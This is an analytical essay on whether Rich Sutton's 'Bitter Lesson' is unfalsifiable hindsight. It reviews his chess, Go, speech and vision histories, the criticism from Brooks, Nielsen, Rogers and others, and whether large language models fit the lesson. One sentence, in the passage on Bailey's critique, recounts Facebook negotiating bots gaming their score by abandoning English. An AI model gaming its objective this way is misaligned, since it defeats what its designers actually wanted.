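# Is Sutton's "Bitter Lesson" hindsight that cannot be falsified?

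## What Sutton claimed and what his critics object to

The bitter lesson is the claim that, over the long run, general artificial intelligence (AI) methods that use growing amounts of computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist, made the claim in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, on 13 March 2019. Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He co-wrote its standard textbook and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

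The essay contains no measurements. Sutton supports the claim with four brief histories of AI research, which he wrote after the winning methods were known. Some readers add that phrases such as "leverage computation" are vague enough to describe any method that succeeds next. If both complaints are right, the histories are poor evidence for the lesson, and no future result could count against it.

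### The argument of the essay

Sutton starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has been falling exponentially. He treats this trend as a generalised form of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Most AI researchers nonetheless work as if their computing power will never grow. That assumption is fairly sensible for a two-year project, and it leaves almost no way to improve a program except to build in more knowledge of the problem, such as what a strong chess position looks like or how the vocal tract shapes a sound. But as the cost keeps falling, far more computation becomes available in somewhat more time than a typical project lasts. Methods that improve with more computation then get better with little extra human thought, and they gain much more than methods that rely on hand-written knowledge.

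Sutton names search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to keep improving with more computing power. Search means trying many possible moves or solutions and keeping the best. Learning means setting a system's internal values from data or experience instead of writing them by hand. Sutton uses "leveraging computation" to mean using either method to turn more computing power into better results.

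Sutton concedes that the two approaches "need not run counter to each other", but he thinks that in practice they tend to. Time that a researcher spends on one is time lost to the other, people grow attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program until it can no longer make good use of a bigger computer. Because the conflict at the centre of the essay is a tendency, a project that successfully combined the two approaches would not contradict anything he wrote.

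The evidence comes from computer chess, the board game Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton condenses the four stories into four numbered "historical observations":

1. Researchers have often tried to put knowledge into their systems.
2. Doing so always helps in the short term, and the researcher enjoys it.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even inhibits further progress.
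4. The breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that scales up computation through search and learning.

These claims differ greatly in strength. The first is hard to dispute because it is qualified by "often". The second contains "always", so a single project in which expert knowledge failed to help even at first would refute it. The third has two parts, and the part about inhibiting progress is much harder to check because it depends on what the field would have achieved if researchers had spent those years on something else. The fourth has no time limit. It also implies that the eventual winner comes from the opposing camp, so it is unclear how to count a winner that combined massive search with a great deal of expert knowledge.

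Sutton ends by arguing that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, and that researchers should therefore stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects or symmetries and build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

### A report, a forecast and a piece of advice

Sutton's essay makes at least three claims without separating them: an account of what happened in AI from roughly the 1950s to 2019, a forecast that general methods will "ultimately" prove the most effective, and advice about what researchers should do. Some of these are easier to test than others.

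A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. "This boiler will break down before Christmas" is falsifiable because a working boiler on Boxing Day would refute it. "This boiler will break down eventually" may well be true, but nobody judging it on a particular day could refute it, since a boiler that works today could still break down later. A falsifiable claim need not be false, and a claim that nobody has refuted may still be falsifiable.

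Sutton's claim about the past can be falsified like other historical claims, by checking it against records. The designers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, published an account of how it worked. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who wrote notes on Sutton's essay, used that account to check how much chess knowledge the machine contained. Anyone can do the same for the other three fields, if people agree on what counts as knowledge.

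Sutton's forecast has no deadline. It says that for every task there is some date T after which the best general method always outperforms the best knowledge-based one. If a knowledge-based method is ahead today, a defender can answer that T has not arrived yet, and can give the same answer every year. No finite record can refute the claim, and none can prove it either, because the losing side could always retake the lead. Nielsen makes a practical version of this objection when he asks whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred. Sutton also gives no number for "by a large margin", the other qualification in his opening sentence.

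Two things weaken the objection that Sutton's forecast cannot be falsified. A forecaster can make it testable by adding a date or an amount of computation, and its premise, that computation keeps getting cheaper, can already be measured. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputed that premise in *A Better Lesson* (2019), citing computer architects who saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year to twenty. Nielsen also expected a gradual slowdown, but guessed that computation per unit of cost might still grow another millionfold over the following few decades. If the price stopped falling altogether, Sutton would lose his reason for believing the forecast, though this would not logically refute it.

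Advice can be good or bad for a particular person, depending heavily on how long that person can wait, but it is not true or false. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero, which DeepMind later built to learn chess by playing against itself, would have lost badly to Deep Blue if somebody had tried its approach in 1997. If so, Sutton's forecast for chess would have been right, but a chess team that acted on it in 1997 would have lost. The advice could be tested by comparing what different research programmes got for their money over a fixed period, though Sutton's essay proposes no such comparison.

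People also use the name "Bitter Lesson" for a fourth claim, that scale is all anyone needs. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine learning, argues against this belief but leaves open whether Sutton or his readers were to blame for it. Sutton does not make this claim in his text. He says that general methods win in the long run, which is compatible with someone having to invent them first.

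### Two charges that can come apart

Hindsight selection means choosing or describing cases to fit a conclusion once their outcomes are known. For example, a family who believe that grandmother's dreams come true retell her dream about water from the night before a pipe burst, and forget the hundred dreams that led to nothing. They also describe the dream selectively. She dreamed of standing by a lake, and calling this a dream about "water" makes it seem to match the burst pipe.

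Learning from past cases is not wrong in itself, but a selected list leaves out the cases needed for comparison. After an earthquake, engineers study the buildings that stayed up as well as the ones that fell.

Critics first charge that Sutton picked four fields in which search and learning had already won, and told each story so that the winning method looked like pure computation and the losing one like human knowledge. Their second charge concerns his vocabulary. If "general", "leverage computation" and "human knowledge" have no fixed boundaries, a defender can redescribe any later success as support by adjusting, after the fact, what the words cover.

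Either charge could be right without the other. If Sutton picked his cases but his terms are clear, the problem is easy to fix by applying those terms to fields he did not mention, or to results that came after March 2019, and seeing which methods won. If he surveyed every field in AI fairly but his terms are loose enough to fit any outcome, more cases would not help, because each new result would be counted as support. The definitions would have to be fixed before anyone looked at the results, and someone other than an advocate would have to do the sorting.

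### Who has made the charge, and when

The first replies came within days and mostly said that Sutton was mistaken. Calling his claim untestable is a different objection, and the two are incompatible when applied to the same statement, because nobody can show a claim to be false unless something could count against it.

Shimon Whiteson of Oxford University replied in a Twitter thread, quoted in Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, that AI has historically succeeded by incorporating human knowledge, which researchers did by trying many things and throwing away the 99% that failed. On 19 March 2019 Brooks gave six reasons for thinking Sutton wrong, and twice used the phrase "sleight of hand" for moving human effort into network design or training data and then not counting it. Brooks comes closest of the early critics to the second charge, because he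 disputes what Sutton counts as human knowledge. Andy Kitchen's *A Meta Lesson*, published around the same time, credited both human ingenuity and massive computation. On 23 March Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, objected to the tasks themselves, arguing that researchers had taken up chess as a sign of intelligence and then confused winning with intelligence.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong came closer to calling the claim empty. In the thread *The bitter lesson, an article about compute vs human*, which was still active after DeepMind announced its game-playing system MuZero in late 2019, one commenter called Sutton's account of Go misleading. The same commenter granted that the case fits "leveraging computation", then asked what else anyone would expect. A claim that nobody would have doubted is uninformative, which is a milder fault than being unfalsifiable. Another commenter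 replied that the success of learning without hand-written heuristics had not been at all obvious beforehand. Nielsen, also writing after MuZero, complained that the claim has no deadline and that excluding operating systems and pocket calculators from AI would be "defining the problem away". He never uses the word unfalsifiable, and concludes that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind.

For several years after that, critics mostly went back to saying that Sutton was wrong. *The ‘Bitter Lesson’ is Wrong*, a post from 2021 or later, blames "misguided purity" for the neglect of methods that combine scale with other improvements. TechTalks' *The real “Bitter Lesson” of artificial intelligence* (2022) rejects the claim that Deep Blue contained no human knowledge and says it is a category mistake to credit Moore's law with the field's advances.

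Critics raised different objections in 2025. Cook (2025), in *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI* in February, remarked only that the opening sentence uses the phrase "most effective" before the essay explains what the comparison is. Breunig (2025), in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* in August, observed that Sutton's examples come from fields with easily quantified objectives. This is a fairly serious point about selection, because search and learning need a clear score. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Game over for pure LLMs*, praised the essay but called its thesis "overstated, and fatally flawed", which again presupposes that evidence can count against it.

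Sympathisers also began to raise the difficulty. Lydia Nottingham, in a post from 2025 or later that lists five further cases in Sutton's favour and promises five counterexamples, wrote that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight", when one paper makes a decade of handcrafted work obsolete. Peike Li, in *Three thoughts on the bitter lesson*, predicted that in 2032 the field will probably see the pre-training of large language models (their first bulk training on text) as a cautionary tale, like hand-coded grammars. In February 2026 Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* treated the lesson as testable, compared it with later results and found Sutton right about the direction.

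Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that because Sutton writes about the knowledge of researchers, he leaves a "giant loophole" for the human-made text that large language models train on. She quotes Sutton from September 2025, when he was unsure whether those models are a case of the bitter lesson.

Metavert's *Scaling Hypothesis vs The Bitter Lesson*, an unsigned comparison whose text refers to 2026, makes the charge of unfalsifiability most plainly, though it stops short of calling the lesson impossible to falsify. It rates the lesson "Hard to falsify" because any win by a domain-specific method can be described as temporary, and the lesson sets no deadline for general methods to overtake it. By contrast, Metavert holds that a sustained plateau despite growing scale would refute the scaling hypothesis, the bet that larger neural networks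 with more data and computation are enough for general intelligence. Metavert still recommends the bitter lesson as the safer guide of the two. It credits the lesson with having "correctly predicted" the rise of deep learning and later shifts in the field, while conceding that the lesson specifically forecast none of them.

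## Do the four historical examples hold up?

Of Sutton's four histories, the one about speech recognition fits the builders' own accounts worst.

### Chess

Sutton writes that "massive, deep search" beat Kasparov in 1997 and dismayed researchers who had relied on human understanding of the game. He is right about the search, since Deep Blue ran on 480 purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second.

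Chess programs can't search to the end of most games, though, so they look some number of moves ahead and score each position they reach with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side has the better position. Deep Blue's designers put much of their chess knowledge into this function. It used roughly 8,000 features of a position, and Nielsen notes that many of them came from expert analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. The designers also set out to encode every evaluation term in the chess books.

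One feature concerned rooks, which move in straight lines along the columns ("files") and rows of the board. A rook is strong on a file with no pawns in its way, and a crude program would give it little credit for a file with a pawn on it. But pawns capture diagonally, so a pawn that could take an enemy pawn (a "levering" pawn) may soon move to the next file and open the rook's path. Deep Blue therefore gave a rook blocked by such a pawn about half the credit it would get on an unblocked file. In a passage Nielsen quotes from their paper, Deep Blue's designers call this feature critically important in Game 2 of the 1997 match. Kasparov resigned that game in a position he might have drawn and, according to the Chessprogramming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, did not recover from the shock.

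Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who designed Deep Blue, name five factors behind its victory: a search engine on a single chip, massively parallel hardware, search extensions (looking further down selected lines of play), a complex evaluation function, and a database of grandmaster games. At least the last two contain chess knowledge. The match cannot show how much those two contributed, because Deep Blue used all five at once.

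The rival camp Sutton describes did exist. Hsu (2007) recalls in *Cracking Go* that many early computer-chess researchers came from psychology or AI and wanted programs to examine only the lines of play that made sense to a human. Deep Blue instead searched an enormous number of positions, and its team used their chess knowledge mainly to score them. So the approach that won in 1997 did without human-style selection of moves but still used chess knowledge. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which fits badly with Sutton's claim that breakthroughs come from an opposing approach.

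Defenders can answer with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess from only the rules, without the kind of hand-written features that filled Deep Blue's evaluation function. Nielsen, who made the hybrid objection, accepts that this supports Sutton's long-run claim. It shows that a later program with more computation could do without the features. But this evidence came two decades after Deep Blue, and the 1997 match remains weak support for the lesson. AlphaZero would have been the better example, yet Sutton mentions learning in chess only in a parenthesis. AlphaZero also did not settle which approach works best in chess. Breunig points out that the top program since 2020 has been Stockfish, which puts a small learned evaluation inside a conventional search program.

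### Go

Sutton says that Go researchers spent enormous effort on avoiding search, and that all of it proved irrelevant "once search was applied effectively at scale". He adds that learning by self-play was "also important".

Deep Blue's kind of search did not carry over easily to Go. Go has more than a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) times as many possible positions as chess, according to *AlphaGo* (2016), Google's announcement of its Go program. Programmers also struggled to write a formula for judging who was ahead in a half-finished game.

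Monte Carlo tree search, the first of the two methods that changed this, gets round the missing formula by playing games out at random. From a given position the program picks a move, plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and records who won. It repeats this thousands of times and spends more of its playouts on moves that have done well. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

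w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts through that move, w is how many of them it won, N is the number of playouts from the position as a whole, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves with a good record and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. The tree of examined moves grows deep where play looks promising and stays shallow elsewhere. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, suggested that this sort of randomness might finally let computers master the game.

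The other change was learned evaluation. AlphaGo's designers trained one neural network to suggest moves worth examining and another to estimate who was winning. This reduced the need for random playouts, and later versions stopped using them.

Neither change was a scaled-up version of Deep Blue's search. Random playouts take time, so the early Monte Carlo programs built smaller trees than the programs before them, and the networks then made the search even more selective. Google wrote in its announcement that brute-force methods, which build a tree of all possible sequences of moves, "don't have a chance in Go".

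AlphaGo searched only promising moves, which is awkward for Sutton because the losing side in chess had wanted to do the same. But AlphaGo used a trained network to pick out those moves, while the chess researchers had tried to write the rules for choosing them by hand. Go is therefore good evidence for learning and rather poor evidence for massive search. Sutton's conclusion survives because he names both, but he wrongly emphasizes search over learning.

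### The DARPA speech competition

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid several groups to build systems that understood connected speech. Sutton says that entrants using knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to newer statistical methods that "did much more computation, based on hidden Markov models".

The programme ran from 1971 to 1976. Its planners asked for a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary, misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, reprint the final comparison:

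| System | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech | Average number of possible next words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5% | 28 | 33 |
| Hearsay-II | 9% and 26% (two grammars) | 85 | 33 and 46 |
| HWIM | 56% | 500 | 196 |
| SDC | 76% | 92 | 105 |

Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, was the only system that clearly met the targets, and it used the least computation of the four. The comparison slightly disadvantages HWIM and SDC, whose grammars allowed many more words at each point in a sentence. But Harpy was both faster and more accurate than Hearsay-II, also from Carnegie Mellon, on the same task and test data.

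Harpy did not use a hidden Markov model either. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a walk through a series of states, roughly the sounds that a speaker intends, which the program cannot observe directly. For each step of a possible path it multiplies two numbers:

P(this state | the previous state) × P(the recorded sound | this state)

and the program picks the path with the highest product overall. The first number, the transition probability, says how likely one sound is to follow another before anybody has listened to the recording.

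Carnegie Mellon did have a system that fits Sutton's description well. It was called Dragon, and James Baker demonstrated it in April 1974. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, reports that Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong over a range of tasks, against 69% for Hearsay-I, an earlier system built from separate modules of speech knowledge. But Dragon was about five to ten times slower, because it searched every possible path. Bruce Lowerre then studied which design choices had helped in each system and built Harpy from the results. In his doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), he explains that he kept Dragon's single network of states but dropped the transition probabilities, and had the program follow only a few of the best paths at a time. Harpy typically had to match only about 3% of the network against each piece of sound.

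Harpy's network was also full of human knowledge. It combined a grammar of permitted sentences, a graph of the possible pronunciations of each word, and rules for how sounds change where two words meet. Compiling all this for the 1,011-word task took 13 hours of computer time and produced 15,000 states. Lowerre used training data to help set the pronunciations and sound templates, so Harpy was partly a learning system. But Erman and colleagues think it beat Hearsay-II partly because its rules for word boundaries were more sophisticated. Reddy calls the speech work one of the few examples in AI where adding knowledge made a system both faster and more accurate.

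Sutton seems to have merged Dragon's advantage over Hearsay-I in 1974 with Harpy's victory in 1976. Harpy, which did not use hidden Markov models, won the competition with the least computation and a great deal of built-in knowledge.

Two points support Sutton. Erman and colleagues also attributed Harpy's accuracy to search: because Lowerre had compiled the knowledge in advance, the program could explore a larger share of the possibilities and was less likely to discard the right one too early. Developments after 1976 also largely fit Sutton's account. Some experts of the time expected progress to come from abandoning statistical pattern recognition and beam search (Harpy's method of keeping only the paths close to the best one). Two decades later, speech researchers thought that experience had vindicated Dennis Klatt, whose 1977 review of the programme had defended the simple structured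 models behind Dragon and Harpy. So speech recognition still supports Sutton's long-run claim, but the competition doesn't. This is the clearest case in his essay of reading a later victory back into an earlier event.

### Vision

Sutton gives computer vision only four sentences. He says early researchers looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" (solid shapes swept out by a cross-section moving along an axis) or SIFT features. SIFT, the scale-invariant feature transform, finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the pattern of light and dark around each one, so a program can recognise the same point when the object is larger or has turned. A person designed that description by hand. Sutton writes that "today all this is discarded" and that modern networks "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

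Sutton's account is broadly right for recognising objects in photographs. After the neural network AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, researchers moved from hand-designed features to convolutional networks, which learn their features from labelled pictures.

With the word "only", however, Sutton concedes that some human knowledge about images remains. In a convolutional network the same small filter slides across the whole picture, so a pattern the network has learned to detect in one corner counts as the same pattern in another. The designers built in this assumption about pictures in advance. Nielsen adds that the best image networks long relied on ideas about symmetry and pooling (merging the signals from neighbouring patches), which people often trace to research on the visual cortex of mammals. When he wrote, attempts to do without image-specific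 structure looked to him like stunts.

Sutton advises against building in simple ways of thinking about space and symmetry, but convolution is one of these, and the vision networks he cites as a success use it. Whether convolution should count as human knowledge depends on how he defines the term. On any definition, these networks contain much less hand-written detail than SIFT did. The vision example therefore supports a weaker lesson, that designers should build in less knowledge about the world, better than it supports building in none.

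### The cases Sutton left out

Sutton passed over operating systems and pocket calculators, and Nielsen adds a third example, integer factorisation, which means splitting a whole number into its prime factors. He says human understanding has improved factorisation far more than Moore's law has, but he gives no figures.

The obvious way to factor a number is to try every possible divisor up to its square root, which takes up to about 10^(d/2) steps for a number with d digits. A computer a million times faster can factor numbers only twelve digits longer in the same time. Mathematicians got much further by finding methods in which the number of steps grows more slowly.

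Nielsen calls the reply that none of these is AI "defining the problem away", because it reserves the name "AI" for problems that hand-written methods have trouble with. If he is right, a survey of AI will always find hand-written methods doing badly. This is a good objection to any general lesson about computing, but it is weaker against Sutton's claim as he worded it, since factorisation was never a central problem of AI.

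Cases from within AI are harder to set aside. The first AI problem-solvers, such as the General Problem Solver, relied on methods meant to work in any field. According to Erman and colleagues, several of the major successes that followed came from programs whose designers believed that a powerful program needs extensive knowledge of its subject. These included Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules, and Mycin, which diagnosed infections. For a time, general methods lost to built-in knowledge. Sutton can call this the short-term gain that he says always comes first, but his essay doesn't mention that general methods had already been tried.

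Nielsen also quotes two physicists who do machine-learning research. Kyle Cranmer says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of calculating how particles interact, are close to hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggests that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the field is weak or hard to express mathematically. That would explain Sutton's list fairly well, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture look like a cat the way physicists can write down a symmetry in a line.

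Breunig's point about easily scored goals holds for all four of Sutton's fields. A win at chess or Go is unambiguous, researchers can check a speech recognition program's transcript against the written text, and people can easily label most pictures. Breunig contrasts these fields with office work, where most organisations struggle to say what good work is, let alone measure it.

Bailey draws a sharper distinction, between scores that measure what people want and scores that only stand in for it. In speech and vision, people want a system that recognises words or objects, and the score measures that. Chess was a stand-in for intelligence, because researchers had assumed that a machine could win only by playing as people do. She compares it to Facebook's negotiating bots, whose designers wanted them to learn to communicate in English. The bots found a way to raise their negotiation score without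 it. On this view, the chess researchers whom Sutton calls bad losers had a point when they complained that brute force "was not how people played chess", because Deep Blue's win didn't settle the question they were studying. Her objection doesn't apply to speech or vision. She and Breunig show that we can't tell from Sutton's examples whether built-in knowledge works better where goals are vague, but neither shows that it does.

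### Forecasts made before the results

Long before Sutton's 2019 essay, others expected progress in AI to depend on computation. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, circulated an essay called *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* on 12 May 1976, with sections on measuring processing power, its rate of growth and connecting many processors. In *Intelligent Machines* (1977), he named the shortage of processing power as the main obstacle to machines with human skills.

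A sceptical reply to the 1976 essay, from the same month, survives in a file under the initials of John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave AI its name. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubts that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, which it puts at a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also expresses the belief that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough.

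Moravec therefore expected to need roughly a millionfold increase in computing power. He was right that a lack of computing power was holding the field back, and his critic's hope for the machines of 1976 has not been realized. But computers a million times as powerful were running well before 2019, and human-level intelligence did not follow, so the critic was also right that power alone would not be enough. Moravec's forecast was mainly about computing power, and it is much less specific than Sutton's claim about which methods would make use of that power.

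Feng-hsiung Hsu's forecast is easier to check because it had a deadline. In October 2007 Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, predicted that a Go machine of world-champion strength was possible within ten years, using essentially the same brute-force analysis that had worked in chess. The forecast was bold, since the best Go programs still lost to good amateurs. AI researchers had also long derided brute force as a cop-out, according to *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, Reliable Plant's news item on his proposal. As late as January 2016, Google wrote that experts had expected to wait at least another decade for a program that could beat an elite professional.

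AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016, about nineteen months before Hsu's deadline. Hsu was right about the result and the date but wrong about the method. In 2014, Schaeffer and colleagues came closer on the method, since AlphaGo did use Monte Carlo tree search, but they emphasized randomness and missed the importance of the neural networks.

These forecasts weaken the charge that people only saw the importance of computation afterwards, though picking out two or three good ones is also selective. In about 1980, Erman and colleagues predicted that many future systems would combine diverse sources of knowledge, as Hearsay-II did, and doubted that Harpy's simple network would cope with more complex tasks. Speech recognition went the other way, which supports Sutton. Hsu's mistake is more of a problem for him. In 2007 Hsu bet that a faster version of Deep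 Blue's search would master Go, but a program that learned to judge positions did so instead. Sutton's phrase "search and learning" covers both approaches, so either result would have fit his claim.

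## Can any success be counted as "leveraging computation"?

Chess has the same problem as Go. Breunig offered Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton, because the best chess program still relies on a conventional search with hand-written rules. One reader of his essay pointed out that Stockfish improves when its search gets more computing power, and that search is half of what Sutton recommends. Another credited Moore's law, without which the program would not run on a phone. A third thought Stockfish leads only because nobody can make money by applying more computation to chess.

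Each answer is reasonable alone, but together they mean no chess program could count against Sutton. Every strong program searches or learns, so its success counts as support for him, and if it also contains a lot of chess knowledge, its lead counts as temporary. Critics have found three ways in which his claim can become unfalsifiable like this.

### Knowledge that survives counts as general

In his 2019 thread, Whiteson objected to the word "only" in Sutton's remark that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is itself a human idea about images. Whiteson complained that such ideas are "deemed minimal and general enough to be acceptable" once they have proved their worth. Human knowledge can never win under this accounting, because hand-made ideas that work are counted as part of the general method and only those that fail are counted as human knowledge.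 Li extends the point to self-play and reinforcement learning, which are also human inventions.

The best reply is that Sutton never asked for AI without inventors. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he said the field does need "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation. A rule about rooks helps only in chess, whereas reinforcement learning helps with any task that has a reward. This distinction answers Li's examples, but Whiteson is right about convolution, which goes against Sutton's own advice not to build in ideas about space and symmetry.

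Protein folding shows how two people can claim the same success. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) sensibly separates knowledge of a field from specialisation in it. As computing power grows, researchers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Being narrow therefore doesn't by itself make a system evidence against the lesson. But Danilo Rezende, in a comment that Nielsen quotes, names protein folding among the fields where rapid progress came from combining machine learning with knowledge such as symmetries. To settle the matter, someone would have to remove the protein knowledge from a working system and measure how much more computation it then needed.

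### Human work that moves elsewhere

Brooks illustrated his "sleight of hand" charge with a stop sign. A network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He says a person would not make this mistake because the two signs are different colours. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface as the same colour in different light. Engineers could build in a stage that handles colour, or collect and label an enormous set of pictures so that the network learns to handle it. Brooks considers the labelling "just as much building knowledge in". He wants researchers to compare the total cost of each solution, including the work of designing special chips to run trained networks.

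A defender can answer that labels are not the kind of knowledge Sutton warned about. His warning was about researchers who build in "how we think we think", and someone can label a photograph "stop sign" without a theory of colour vision. This is a good answer, but Sutton can no longer give it, because he now counts the ordinary text that language models learn from as human knowledge. Most of the people who wrote that text were not explaining how minds work either.

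A better criterion is whether progress would continue without engineers. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and the co-founder of his company Oak Lab, suggested it in the Sequoia Capital interview. An interviewer had asked whether synthetic data, meaning training examples that a program generates, counts as a general method that leverages computation. Sutton said no, and Javed asked who would generate the data if the engineers at the big AI companies all went on vacation. People have to decide which synthetic data is good, so progress still depends on them. When the interviewer brought up self-driving companies that train mostly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to correct the simulator whenever it differed from real roads.

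Javed's question suggests a way to do Brooks's accounting: count the human work that each further improvement requires. Convolution does well by this measure, since people designed it once and could then use it on ever larger computers. Labelling does badly, because more labels require more labellers. The criterion is clear enough to apply before anyone knows which method will win. But Deep Blue also does badly, since its designers kept adding chess features after studying lost games, so a definition strict enough to answer Brooks would exclude the first success in Sutton's essay.

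Li thinks human knowledge "keeps moving upstream". Researchers once designed features by hand, then network architectures, then a system's objectives, and now they decide what counts as a good result. Computation takes over each kind of work in turn. If this is right, then in any given year Brooks will be correct that people are doing something essential, and Sutton will be correct that much of it won't last. But Li's view is also hard to refute, because people can always find another job further upstream.

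### The missing deadline

Third, the word "ultimately" lets a defender of the lesson call any win for built-in knowledge temporary. As Nielsen complains, it also leaves researchers unsure whether to bet on knowledge, computation or a mixture over the next five to ten years.

Sutton's essay gives a rough timescale. He compares the growth of computation with the length of a research project, and says that Go followed the pattern of chess after a further 20 years. A defender of the lesson could therefore accept a time limit of, say, 25 years. If a knowledge-based method stayed ahead for longer than that while computation kept getting cheaper, that would count against the lesson. Sutton has not proposed such a limit, but his argument allows one.

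Li has set a deadline for a related claim, that whenever one way of scaling stalls, the field finds another. To make this "falsifiable rather than retroactive astrology", he says he would be wrong if, at the end of 2027, multi-agent systems (teams of AI programs working together) still lead the major tests of ability and no new way of scaling has improved computing efficiency more than tenfold on any of those tests. This prediction could fail, although the two sides would need to agree beforehand on what counts as a "new" way of scaling. Its failure wouldn't refute Sutton, who never said that the field would find new ways to scale on such a schedule.

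### Large language models

Large language models are the biggest success in AI since Sutton wrote his essay, but it is hard to say whether they support its lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), a September podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel told Sutton that people use the essay to justify scaling these models up. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the lesson. He said that they clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge and their growth depends on a finite internet. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he said would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

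By the time of the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton had settled on calling large language models both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson. They are a positive example because they let developers turn enormous amounts of computation into ability, and a negative one because the supply of human text eventually limits them, as he would expect of anything that relies on human knowledge. So he takes both their rise and their eventual limits as support for the lesson.

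One outcome would count against this claim, even though it sounds unfalsifiable. Suppose that in 2045 the best systems still start from human text, and systems that don't still trail them after decades of cheaper computation. Patel put a version of this forecast to Sutton, in which most future computation goes into learning from experience but language models are the starting point. Sutton agreed that nothing in principle stops people from starting with human knowledge, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He has therefore ruled out this outcome before the result is known.

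Many people who quote Sutton would count the same outcome as a victory for him. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, wrote in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that researchers at the leading labs took it for granted that language models were "bitter lesson pilled", their phrase for anything that benefits automatically from added computation. He found it amusing that Sutton was not so sure. Marcus, who had rejected the lesson, wrote that one could replace Sutton's name with his own in Sutton's criticism of the models. The lesson can't be tested as a forecast if Sutton and its admirers disagree about which result would confirm it.

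Sutton's uncertainty doesn't make his claim empty, though. A system can depend heavily on both computation and human knowledge, and then "mixed" is the right answer. Other cases are clearer, such as a hand-written grammar, which relies mostly on human knowledge, and AlphaZero, which relies mostly on computation. But his essay gives no rule for dividing the credit in a mixed case, which is a serious gap when that is the case people care about.

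Rogers argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that much of the credit for LLMs' success belongs to human knowledge. A program that plays Go can generate as many games as it needs and select which positions to practise, but somebody has to write text, so developers must take what exists. She thinks that scaling has made models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, because developers now pick training data to raise scores on particular tests. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. In her slides for a 2026 conference, Rogers grants that synthetic text can teach a model the format of a summary, but says that the facts in the summary must keep coming from people.

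This argument is convincing for facts and for language, since no amount of computation will reveal what a new slang word means to the people who use it. It is weaker where a computer can check the answer. Patel mentioned that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to planning, because the system has the goal of finding a proof. Rogers limits her conclusion in a similar way, holding that dependence on people is unavoidable where human knowledge is a big part of what the system has to model.

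In *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, Trask defends human text as a way to save computation. He estimates that relearning everything nature and humanity have found out could take more than 10^50 operations, while the AI models of the time used around 10^26. Closing that gap would take about 80 doublings of computing power, or 160 years at one doubling every two years. The estimate is extremely rough. It includes the neural activity of every organism in our ancestry, and a well-designed learning method might need far less computation than evolution did. Still, it shows how much Sutton's claim depends on the word "ultimately", since learning from experience alone could win in the end but too late to be useful to anyone now alive.

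### Is the narrow reading a tautology?

Some readers avoid the argument about human knowledge by leaving human knowledge out of the lesson. The machine-learning researcher Finbarr Timbers reads Sutton as saying that methods which scale with computation outperform methods which don't. Patel, reflecting on the interview for the Dwarkesh Podcast, took the lesson to be that researchers want techniques which "most effectively and scaleably leverage compute". Using human text is acceptable on this narrow reading. Patel compares it to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation. Rogers describes a broader reading, in which approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation instead.

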